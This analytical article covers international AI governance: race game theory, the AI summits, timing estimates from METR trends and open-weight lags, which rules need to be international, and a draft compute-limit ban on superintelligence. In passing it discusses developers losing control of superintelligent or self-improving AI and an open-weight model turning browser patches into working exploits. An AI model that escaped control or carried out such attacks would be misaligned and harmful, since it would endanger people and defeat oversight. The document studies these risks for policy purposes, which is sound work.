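# International rules for advanced AI: setting deployment standards, sharing the benefits and acting in time

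## The problem that international AI rules are meant to solve

International AI governance is states' attempt to agree on how companies and governments may build, test and release advanced AI systems, and on who shares in the gains. It is modeled on older international regimes for nuclear material, aircraft, medicines and disease control. At the end of 2026, it consists mostly of declarations, shared scientific reports and voluntary promises by companies. No treaty yet sets tests that the most capable systems must pass.

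The case for international AI rules rests largely on incentives. States and companies that would all prefer to develop AI carefully may still develop it carelessly, because each fears that the others will be careless or hopes to gain from their caution. How to prevent this depends on the kind of cooperation problem they face, because a remedy for one kind can do almost nothing for another.

### Terms

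A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability that any model has reached, so the models that qualify change as AI improves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international body with Chinese and foreign experts, defines frontier AI by ability alone, with no fixed threshold of size or computation. It also includes agents, systems that use a model to plan and carry out tasks with tools. This wider definition covers more of the risk but makes developers less sure whether a rule applies to their products.

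Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on the law blog Inside Privacy. Rule-writers like the measure because a company can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a proxy for a model's ability, since developers can also improve a model by refining it after the main training run or by using more computation for each answer.

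Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by releasing it publicly, selling access to it through an online service or using it inside the company that built it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company can patch or withdraw a model at any time if it only sells access online, but it cannot recall copies of a model whose parameters it has published.

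States can put their agreements in several forms. A technical standard describes tests or procedures in enough detail for an engineer to follow, and it is voluntary for companies unless a law, contract or treaty makes it compulsory. A political declaration records what governments intend but does not legally bind them. A binding treaty creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no tests for frontier models. *Global Governance of AI*, a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, notes that shared principles can later become technical standards. The survey lists no existing initiative on compliance.

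### Who builds frontier models, and why national rules leak

At the end of 2026, a few American companies lead the AI frontier. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. Dozens of companies compete in China, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 months.

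The US government could regulate all of the most advanced AI by itself, but only for a few months at a time, because companies outside its reach then release models with similar abilities, often as files that anyone can download. Harms also cross borders, since an attacker in one country can use a model from a second to attack a power grid in a third. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) adds that AI companies can generally relocate with ease, so strict national rules may lead countries to compete by loosening theirs. That is probably less of a concern now than in 2019, because a company that depends on enormous data centers cannot move so quickly.

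There is still a case for leaving AI rules to individual countries. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a great power may gain so much from safety that it provides it whatever others do, and the rest of the world benefits without contributing. The United States is an obvious candidate. But they also warn that great powers acting separately may push each other into a race, which changes what each can do without falling behind.

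### A race, and how one number changes it

A developer bears the full cost of its safety work, but much of the protection goes to people who paid nothing, so everyone has a reason to let somebody else pay. Drug companies also profit from speed, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make carelessness expensive in established industries. No regulator or court has that sort of power over states.

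In a simple model, two states have AI industries of equal strength. Each can be careful (test fully, hold back any model that fails and accept the delay) or cut corners. The table shows State A's payoffs on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. State B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | State B is careful | State B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is careful** | 3 | 0 |
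| **State A cuts corners** | 4 | 1 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by cutting corners. So A does better by cutting corners whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cut corners and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

Trusting B would not make A careful. Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful is then worth 3p to A, and cutting corners is worth 4p + (1 − p), which is 3p + 1. Cutting corners is worth 1 more for every value of p, so A would do it even if A were certain that B would be careful. Inspectors without any power to punish would only document the cheating.

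Getting both sides to be careful requires enforcement. Any penalty above 1 for cutting corners lowers the 4 below 3 and the 1 below 0, so being careful becomes the better choice whatever B does. This is the expected penalty, so if inspectors catch only half of all violations, the actual penalty must exceed 2. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which analyzes AI development as a race of this type, lists the obstacles to enforcement: no world authority can impose the penalty, developers can train and copy models in secret, and people may not agree which abilities are dangerous until somebody has built them.

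If the 4 becomes a 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, a state that cuts corners against a careful rival still gets ahead, but the danger from its own hurried model cancels most of the gain. A now prefers to be careful if B is careful (3 against 2), and to cut corners if B does (1 against 0). There are two stable outcomes, one where both states are careful and a worse one where both cut corners. This is an assurance problem, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt. If B is careful with probability p, being careful is still worth 3p to A, while cutting corners is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so A will be careful whenever p is above one half.

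Trust was irrelevant when the payoff for cheating while the other side complies was 4. With that payoff at 2, A's choice depends on whether it trusts B, and the remedy is verification, which lets each party check that the other is keeping the agreement. Verification raises p, A's confidence that B will comply. It can also raise the payoff of 0 for complying while the other side cheats, because a state that spots cheating early can respond before it has fallen far behind. If early warning raises that payoff to 0.5, A needs only one-in-three confidence in B.

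Much of the dispute about international AI rules is about whether this entry is a 4 or a 2, which nobody can observe directly. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues for the 2. It starts from the racers' own premise that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give the winner a decisive military advantage. Without that advantage, racing would make no strategic sense. But a system that could overwhelm every army would be ruinous if its makers lost control of it. It would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was ready, and would give whoever ran it enormous power at home. These dangers grow with the military advantage, so each state should prefer restraint if it expects restraint from the other.

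Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will build one.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) varies the numbers in a model where two states of unequal strength each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that hits both. When the harm from losing control is small relative to the value of winning, the only stable outcome is for both to race. When the harm is greater, the states can face an assurance problem, and when it is very large, each pauses whatever the other does. Racing is most tempting when the states are closely matched, and a pause is possible in more cases when the winner gains a smaller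 advantage. The table above assumes equal states, so it omits another outcome of the model, in which the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard races to overtake it.

This shows that a pause can be rational, but not that it is rational now. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. They quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which objects that a unilateral moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. That is correct about pausing alone, which is the 0 in both versions of the table, but it doesn't apply to a pause that both sides can check.

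The answer need not be the same for all of AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Two states could be in both situations at once, competing fiercely over capability while each would gladly run the same pre-release tests if the other did. If so, a shared testing standard is easier to agree on than a shared limit on progress.

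Verification can also make a race more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the end of a race, when a lagging state can see exactly how close its rival is to winning and rushes out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification would probably make an agreement more stable overall, because a cheater would find it harder to build a large lead.

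*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes combining verification with sharing the prize, and the original table shows why this could work. If a state that wins by cutting corners hands over an amount t to its careful rival, the winner's payoff falls from 4 to 4 − t and the rival's rises from 0 to t. For any t above 1, being careful is again the better choice in both columns, just as with a penalty. This works only if the loser believes the winner will hand over the amount.

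### The weakest link

The discussion so far has involved only two players. This simplification is acceptable for models that only a few companies can build, but it fails once many actors can release or run a dangerous model.

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that for some goods the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. A sea wall, for example, protects an island only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Guarding against the release of a dangerous AI model has the same structure. Suppose nine countries guard against it at level 9 and a tenth at level 2. All ten are then protected only at level 2, so raising the tenth country to level 5 helps all of them, while raising one of the others to level 10 has no effect.

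Open-weight models come close to this pattern, since one careless release is enough to cause harm. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the think tank CFG, describes an open-weight release that relied on the developer's internal safety framework, with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Those models may also have been safe, but outsiders had no way to tell. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months for cyber abilities, and users can remove these models' guardrails.

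Penalties are a poor tool when the weakest link is a country that lacks the means to comply. Fining a country that has no testing laboratory does not give it one. Such a country needs help, and the agreement needs to include every country that could be the weakest link. The eradication of smallpox is an encouraging precedent. Barrett (2007) notes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, so success depended on assistance from others. But raising the money was hard, even though the global benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1.

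Capacity to govern AI is also limited. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment, governing open-source models or reporting incidents. The sample is small and provides little evidence about other countries, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be better prepared.

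The weakest-link picture does not fit every country or all safety work. A country that cannot build, modify or host a dangerous model cannot be the weakest link for its release, however poor its laws. Some safety work follows the opposite rule, which Hirshleifer called best-shot, where the largest single contribution sets the overall level. For example, one laboratory that finds a better way to test models can give it to everyone. States may hesitate to share such work because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, research that makes models safer often makes them more capable too.

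### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have taken up these problems at four summits. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The countries there also commissioned a series of scientific reports. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named someone to its advisory panel. The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies and a plan to link national AI institutes. The United States then promoted the International Network of AI Safety Institutes for joint testing, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for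 AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The Paris summit in February 2025 shifted attention from safety toward investment and inclusion, and produced a statement that the United States and Britain declined to sign. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 ended with another voluntary declaration, which emphasized access and development. None of these texts sets a penalty for violations. Nine months after New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that AI had set off an uncontrolled race. He was still asking states to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

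## How to estimate the time available

People often say that AI capabilities outpace governance. Checking whether this is true of a particular ability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help, requires comparing three periods.

Institutional lead time runs from the first serious proposal of an international rule to the day somebody applies the rule and checks compliance. Warning runs from the same proposal to the first model with the ability. Diffusion lag runs from that first model to the point at which many actors can obtain the ability. The rule comes too late when

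institutional lead time > warning + diffusion lag

Suppose governments propose a rule 10 months before the ability appears, and the ability then takes six months to spread. They have 16 months, so a rule that takes 40 months will be two years late. If nobody proposes a rule until the ability appears, they have only the six-month diffusion lag.

This condition applies to dangers that grow as an ability spreads. If the first model with the ability is already dangerous, for instance because its developer could lose control of it, the diffusion lag adds no time and the rule has to be working before the warning period ends.

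### How quickly abilities spread

The release of an open-weight model is a reasonable marker of when many actors obtain an ability. To measure the lag behind closed models, analysts take the open model's test score and look up when a closed model first reached it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a single index of test results to estimate how many days behind open-weight models are. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the start of December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. Older releases fall in the same range: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

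An open-weight model's lag behind closed models is smallest on its release day and grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so measuring only on that day understates the lag. Kimi's lag had reached 93 days by December 3. Epoch AI's four-month average avoids this problem because it covers every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. But the method is lenient, because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed one is clearly better. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average is six months. The lenient method gave three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025, so the lag on general ability has, if anything, grown slightly.

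In cyber abilities, which matter more for security, the lag shrank and then roughly held steady. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found a lag of four months on the short tasks and almost seven on the networks, down from six to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then matched Kimi with a closed model from June, a lag of about five months. Although the lag has been steady, the hacking abilities that have spread to open-weight models have changed greatly. Closed models had made some of their biggest jumps in hacking ability in the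 spring, and in July AISI could not tell whether open-weight models would repeat them.

These figures probably understate the gap between the best closed and open models. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers cannot practice for, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. But governments can't make much use of a lead they do not know about, and secrecy may not preserve it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security.

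The lag also depends on who the "many actors" are. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, which a criminal group can rent but a teenager probably can't afford for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. So the lag is two to seven months for a company or a capable criminal group, and up to 12 months for someone with a good home computer.

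### The falling cost of a fixed ability

An ability also spreads as it gets cheaper to use. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The two models are comparable on AISI's short tasks, so the price of roughly the same ability fell by a factor of 45 in the five months between their releases. This is an extreme case, and the difference was smaller between GLM-5.2, at $6.12 per task, and its nearest equivalent, Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17. Both comparisons use advertised prices, which a company may set below its costs to win customers.

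The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen too. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) have almost the same ability score, 147 and 148. Epoch estimates that Grok took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and Kimi 5.8 × 10^24, so Grok took 86 times as much compute. GPT-5, which scored 150, took about 11 times as much as Kimi. Epoch labels its figures for Grok and GPT-5 speculative, and a follower can save a lot of compute by copying methods that a pioneer had to discover. Even an 11-fold reduction would let many more companies afford to match last year's best models.

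Cheaper training has not shortened the measured lag in general ability, because the most advanced models have kept improving too. But it makes the lag harder to lengthen, because a government that wants to slow the spread of advanced AI has more developers to restrain.

### How much warning there is

Warning is harder to estimate than diffusion lag because it requires a forecast. The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model would complete with a 50% success rate. METR times experts on software, machine-learning and security tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts its success rate from task length. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually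 finishes in much less than two hours.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time falls to 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses different machine-learning tasks, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months (about 146 days), close to the 131-day figure.

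The trend gives a warning period once one has chosen a starting horizon and a dangerous one:

warning = doubling time × log₂(dangerous horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the best model can do 16-hour tasks, and an attack that governments want to prevent would take an expert 160 hours. The horizon has to grow tenfold, which is 3.3 doublings. That takes 21 months at the slowest of METR's rates, 14 at the middle one and 10 at the fastest.

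The doubling time is known more reliably than the current time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with allowance for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at the middle rate adds or removes about five months of warning. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of those. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, so the trend may be least informative when governments need it.

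AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR study of Anthropic, which estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. If the estimate is right and time horizons also grow twice as fast, the 10 months become five.

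Some evidence suggests the warning could be longer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times what OpenAI observes and 41 times what Google observes. If a gap of 33 times applied to the dangerous ability too, it would add about 22 months of warning at the middle rate. Whether it applies depends on how much the ability resembles METR's tests. Breaking into a server is much like them because it has a clear goal and a clear sign of success, while research inside a company is messy and full of unwritten context.

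### How long international rules take

The table gives dates for four older regimes and one new one, with the months since the first serious proposal in parentheses. The EU AI Act is a law rather than a treaty, but 27 countries had to agree on it and it covers general-purpose AI models.

| Regime | First serious proposal | Signature or adoption | Entry into force | First working inspection, payment or penalty |
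|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961, UN resolution proposed by Ireland | July 1968 (79) | March 1970 (99) | February 1972, first inspection agreement under the treaty takes effect, in Finland (122) |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | May 1981, UN Environment Programme starts work on a convention | September 1987 (76) | January 1989 (91) | January 1991, fund for poorer countries opens (115) |
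| WHO Pandemic Agreement | November 2020, call by the president of the European Council | May 2025, adoption only (54) | Needs an annex, then 60 ratifications | Follows entry into force |
| EU AI Act | April 2021, European Commission's draft | June 2024 (38) | August 2024 (39) | August 2026, power to fine makers of general-purpose models (63) |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2025, Chinese proposal | July 2026 (12) | No date given at signing | No date given at signing |

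The date a rule is signed is a poor guide to when it starts to protect anyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's first inspection agreement took effect 43 months after the treaty was signed, and the EU could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until 25 months after it adopted its AI Act. The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement without settling how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. They left that to an annex due in May 2026, and no country can sign the agreement until the members adopt the annex.

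States took only a year to reach a signed agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders and describes the organization's aim as promoting cooperation and governance. The short timeline is evidence that states can set up an AI body quickly, but it is weak evidence of how quickly they could agree on tests for frontier models, which would require some of them to give something up.

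Estimates of how long an agreement took depend heavily on the starting date. The Montreal Protocol looks much faster if one starts from March 1985, when states signed a framework convention on the ozone layer. The protocol was signed 30 months later, and the first limits on ozone-destroying chemicals took effect after 51 months, in July 1989. The nuclear case looks much slower if one starts from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because nearly 26 years passed before the Finnish agreement. Hatz reports that one study in the review argues that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If so, most of the delay was spent waiting for political conditions to change, and faster drafting would not have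 helped.

The table also leaves out proposals that never became rules, so it probably makes international rule-making look faster than it is. But states can move quickly after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents was in force by October. The convention requires little of its members beyond reporting accidents that could affect other countries.

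### A worked example

This example uses the attack that would need 160 hours of expert work. In the slow case, the horizon doubles every 196 days and the ability counts as widespread only when it runs on home computers. The middle case uses a doubling time of 131 days and the stricter of Epoch AI's two averages. The fast case assumes that progress has doubled in speed and that an open-weight model follows as quickly as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. The two lead times are 51 months, which is the most generous count for the Montreal Protocol, and 24 months, which is less than any rule in the table took.

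| Months | Slow AI progress | Middle | Fast AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 21 | 14 | 5 |
| Diffusion lag | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Time available | 33 | 20 | 7 |
| Rule that takes 51 months | 18 late | 31 late | 44 late |
| Rule that takes 24 months | 9 early | 4 late | 17 late |

If the rule takes 51 months, it is late in every case, and the pace of AI affects only how late. Going from the fastest to the slowest assumption adds 10 months to the time available through the diffusion lag and 16 through the warning. When a treaty takes five years, it makes little difference whether open-weight models trail by four months or six. Institutional lead time varies far more, from 51 months to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 122, and it is the only one of the three factors that can by itself change whether the rule arrives in time.

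The diffusion lag starts to matter if the rule takes 24 months to make. In the middle case, the rule is then four months late, and using either the warning time or the diffusion lag from the slow case would be enough to put it on time. For restrictions that governments can impose within weeks, which a later section covers, a few months of lag could determine whether they take effect in time.

Governments could also propose the rule earlier, and each month earlier would add a month of warning. For the 51-month rule to be on time in the middle case, they would have to propose it 45 months before the ability appeared. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 131 days, the best models at that point could manage tasks of about seven minutes, which is roughly METR's estimate for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Few governments would have agreed to restrict autonomous hacking based on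 what GPT-4o could do.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with the motor car. Dust was a real nuisance, and the commission could not have studied traffic jams or suburbs that did not yet exist.

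The EU AI Act had the same problem. The Commission's draft of April 2021 contained no duties for makers of general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. If the draft had passed unchanged a year later, the law would have come early but would not have covered the systems that now cause the most concern.

Open-weight models are even harder to control once they are widespread than Collingridge's dilemma suggests, because no government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Cities, by contrast, can rebuild around fewer cars, though at great cost.

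The problem of acting early, with too little information, may be less severe for AI. METR's trend is crude, but the royal commission had nothing like it for cars, and testers can look for a dangerous ability in a closed model months before an open-weight one has it. Political power also does not always decline with time. Hatz describes how the atomic bomb made radical proposals respectable between 1944 and 1951, including some under which states would have handed the technology to an international body. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse and whose errors show up quickly. For AI, that favors adopting a rule early and making its tests easy to revise over waiting until the right tests are known.

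### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that AI is moving too fast for ordinary institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption moves only as fast as people and organizations change their habits. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Adoption is even slower in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine. If AI's effects take decades to arrive, a lead time of five or ten years would not be disastrous.

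Naam's figures support them on the gap between test results and real work, as do METR's own caveats. The AI agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the use of AI in the economy, and diffusion lag measures the spread of an ability. Use is the right measure for harms such as job losses and unfair hiring decisions, which grow with the number of firms that use AI. A parliament can watch these harms build up and respond. A cyberattack needs only one capable user who has downloaded the model, regardless of how many companies have adopted it.

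Slow adoption can even make such attacks worse, because the slow adopters are often the defenders. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Until users install a published fix, attackers have time to do the same.

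Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, and that the best place to protect against misuse is in the systems under attack rather than in the model. AISI describes the diffusion lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools without safeguards. That is plausible for a large bank, but a small hospital that takes a year to update its software will get little from a lag of four to seven months.

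## Deciding which rules have to be international

International rules take years to negotiate, and adding less urgent subjects to the talks would probably delay the urgent ones. Bengio and colleagues list other drawbacks of international coordination: states give up some sovereignty, have less freedom to fit rules to their own circumstances, and try out fewer approaches. A rule should therefore be international only if national rules would fail without it.

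### A test for each candidate rule

Three questions help to decide whether a rule has to be international:

- Does the harm cross borders?
- Does one lax country undo the caution of the rest?
- Would different national rules do no worse than a common one?

A rule has to be international if the answers to the three questions are yes, yes and no. A harm can cross borders without one lax country undoing everyone else's work. For example, factory smoke can drift into a neighbouring country, but the neighbour still gets cleaner air by regulating its own factories.

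*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) uses four similar factors: harm across borders, companies moving to wherever the rules are loosest, countries' unequal capacity to govern, and incompatible rules that split markets. It found strong benefits from international rules in five of the nine policy areas it examined: model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, oversight of computing providers and content provenance (records of where an image or text came from). The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias. The paper's test is easier to meet than the one used here, because states can benefit from a common rule that they could manage without, such as a shared format for labeling AI-made images.

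### Five candidate rules

| Candidate rule | Does the harm cross borders? | Does one lax country undo the rest? | Would different national rules do no worse? | Must it be international? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help with biological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No release of models that can carry out serious cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No AI that improves itself without human direction | Yes, if its developer loses control | Yes, if the country has enough chips | No | Yes, at first among a few states |
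| Chatbot safety for children | Mostly no | No | Yes | No, with one exception |
| Copyright in training data | Yes | Partly | Mostly yes | No, though it would help |

A pathogen spreads no matter where it was made, and a person planning a biological attack would use whichever model helped most. The limit on what models may do therefore has to be the same everywhere. Countries can still enforce it differently, for example by licensing models in advance or prosecuting developers afterwards.

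Rules on releasing models that can carry out cyberattacks also have to be international, because attackers anywhere can download an open-weight model. Rules on defenses can stay national. For example, a country that makes its hospitals install security updates quickly is safer even if its neighbors do nothing.

Whether self-improving AI needs an international rule depends on how dangerous it could become, which is disputed. If the worst outcome were that one company became very rich, that company's government could handle it, but if the developer could lose control of the system, other countries would be in danger too. Only a few countries have enough chips to develop such systems, so an agreement among them might suffice for some years. It would have to cover what companies do internally, since the danger could arise before any release.

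Chatbot safety for children mostly doesn't need international rules, although it attracts a lot of international campaigning. Euronews' *Profit over safety* (2026) reports that a global coalition called for measures ahead of a UN summit in July. A government can fine or block a chatbot that harms children in its own country, and lax rules elsewhere do little to weaken that protection. Countries also disagree about age limits and parental control, and trying different rules shows which ones work. The exception is AI-generated images of child abuse, because people anywhere can make them with an open-weight model and share them worldwide.

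A company can train a model on copyrighted novels in a country that permits the copying, then sell the model in countries that do not. Those countries can still demand payment as a condition of sale. *AI regulation* describes how governments use intellectual property rules to promote national interests, and how they must balance the risk that companies exploit the loosest rules against the risk that countries adopt incompatible ones. A common rule would reduce both risks, but it is less urgent because a court can compensate an author years later.

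### Three levels of ambition

Governments that agree on which dangers need international rules may still disagree on how much to do about them, and some people doubt that much can be done. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that there is currently no path to an ambitious global arrangement. It recommends that the United States first build domestic rules that other countries could copy, so that it is ready if a brief opportunity for cooperation appears.

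The most modest international option is for states to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. Even rivals could agree to this, because no government wants terrorists to have such tools and none would have to give up a lead. It would also fill a gap, since the Future of Life Institute lists no existing initiative on AI emergencies. Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups is much harder than sharing warnings, because every company would have to protect its models from theft and refrain from publishing the weights of dangerous ones. These requirements already come close to a common standard for the most capable models.

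Common minimum standards would require every frontier model to pass the same basic tests, while each country could demand more. The main argument for them is that they limit competition to loosen rules. The United Nations University warns that such competition could sacrifice safety for short-term gains. Companies would also benefit if one set of tests satisfied many governments. Xinhua reports that Guterres compares AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he says earned public trust because governments held the makers to account. The weakness of a minimum standard is that a dangerous model could pass the tests and be permitted.

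People who want a ban on superintelligence think no existing test is good enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal for a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. Developers train a model instead of writing its behavior line by line, and they can't reliably tell what goals it has acquired. A standards body would know no more than developers do about how to make a superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues add that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that governments routinely act on much smaller risks from nuclear power.

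### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The draft would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition open to all states, with each holding a veto. It limits training compute as follows:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
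| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

These limits are far below current practice. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as the ban allows, and even Kimi K2.5, which used far less, took about six times the allowed amount. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

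Inspectors can enforce a compute limit only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in facilities open to monitoring. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of 16 H100s could not do much prohibited training in a reasonable time. Under good conditions, the chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

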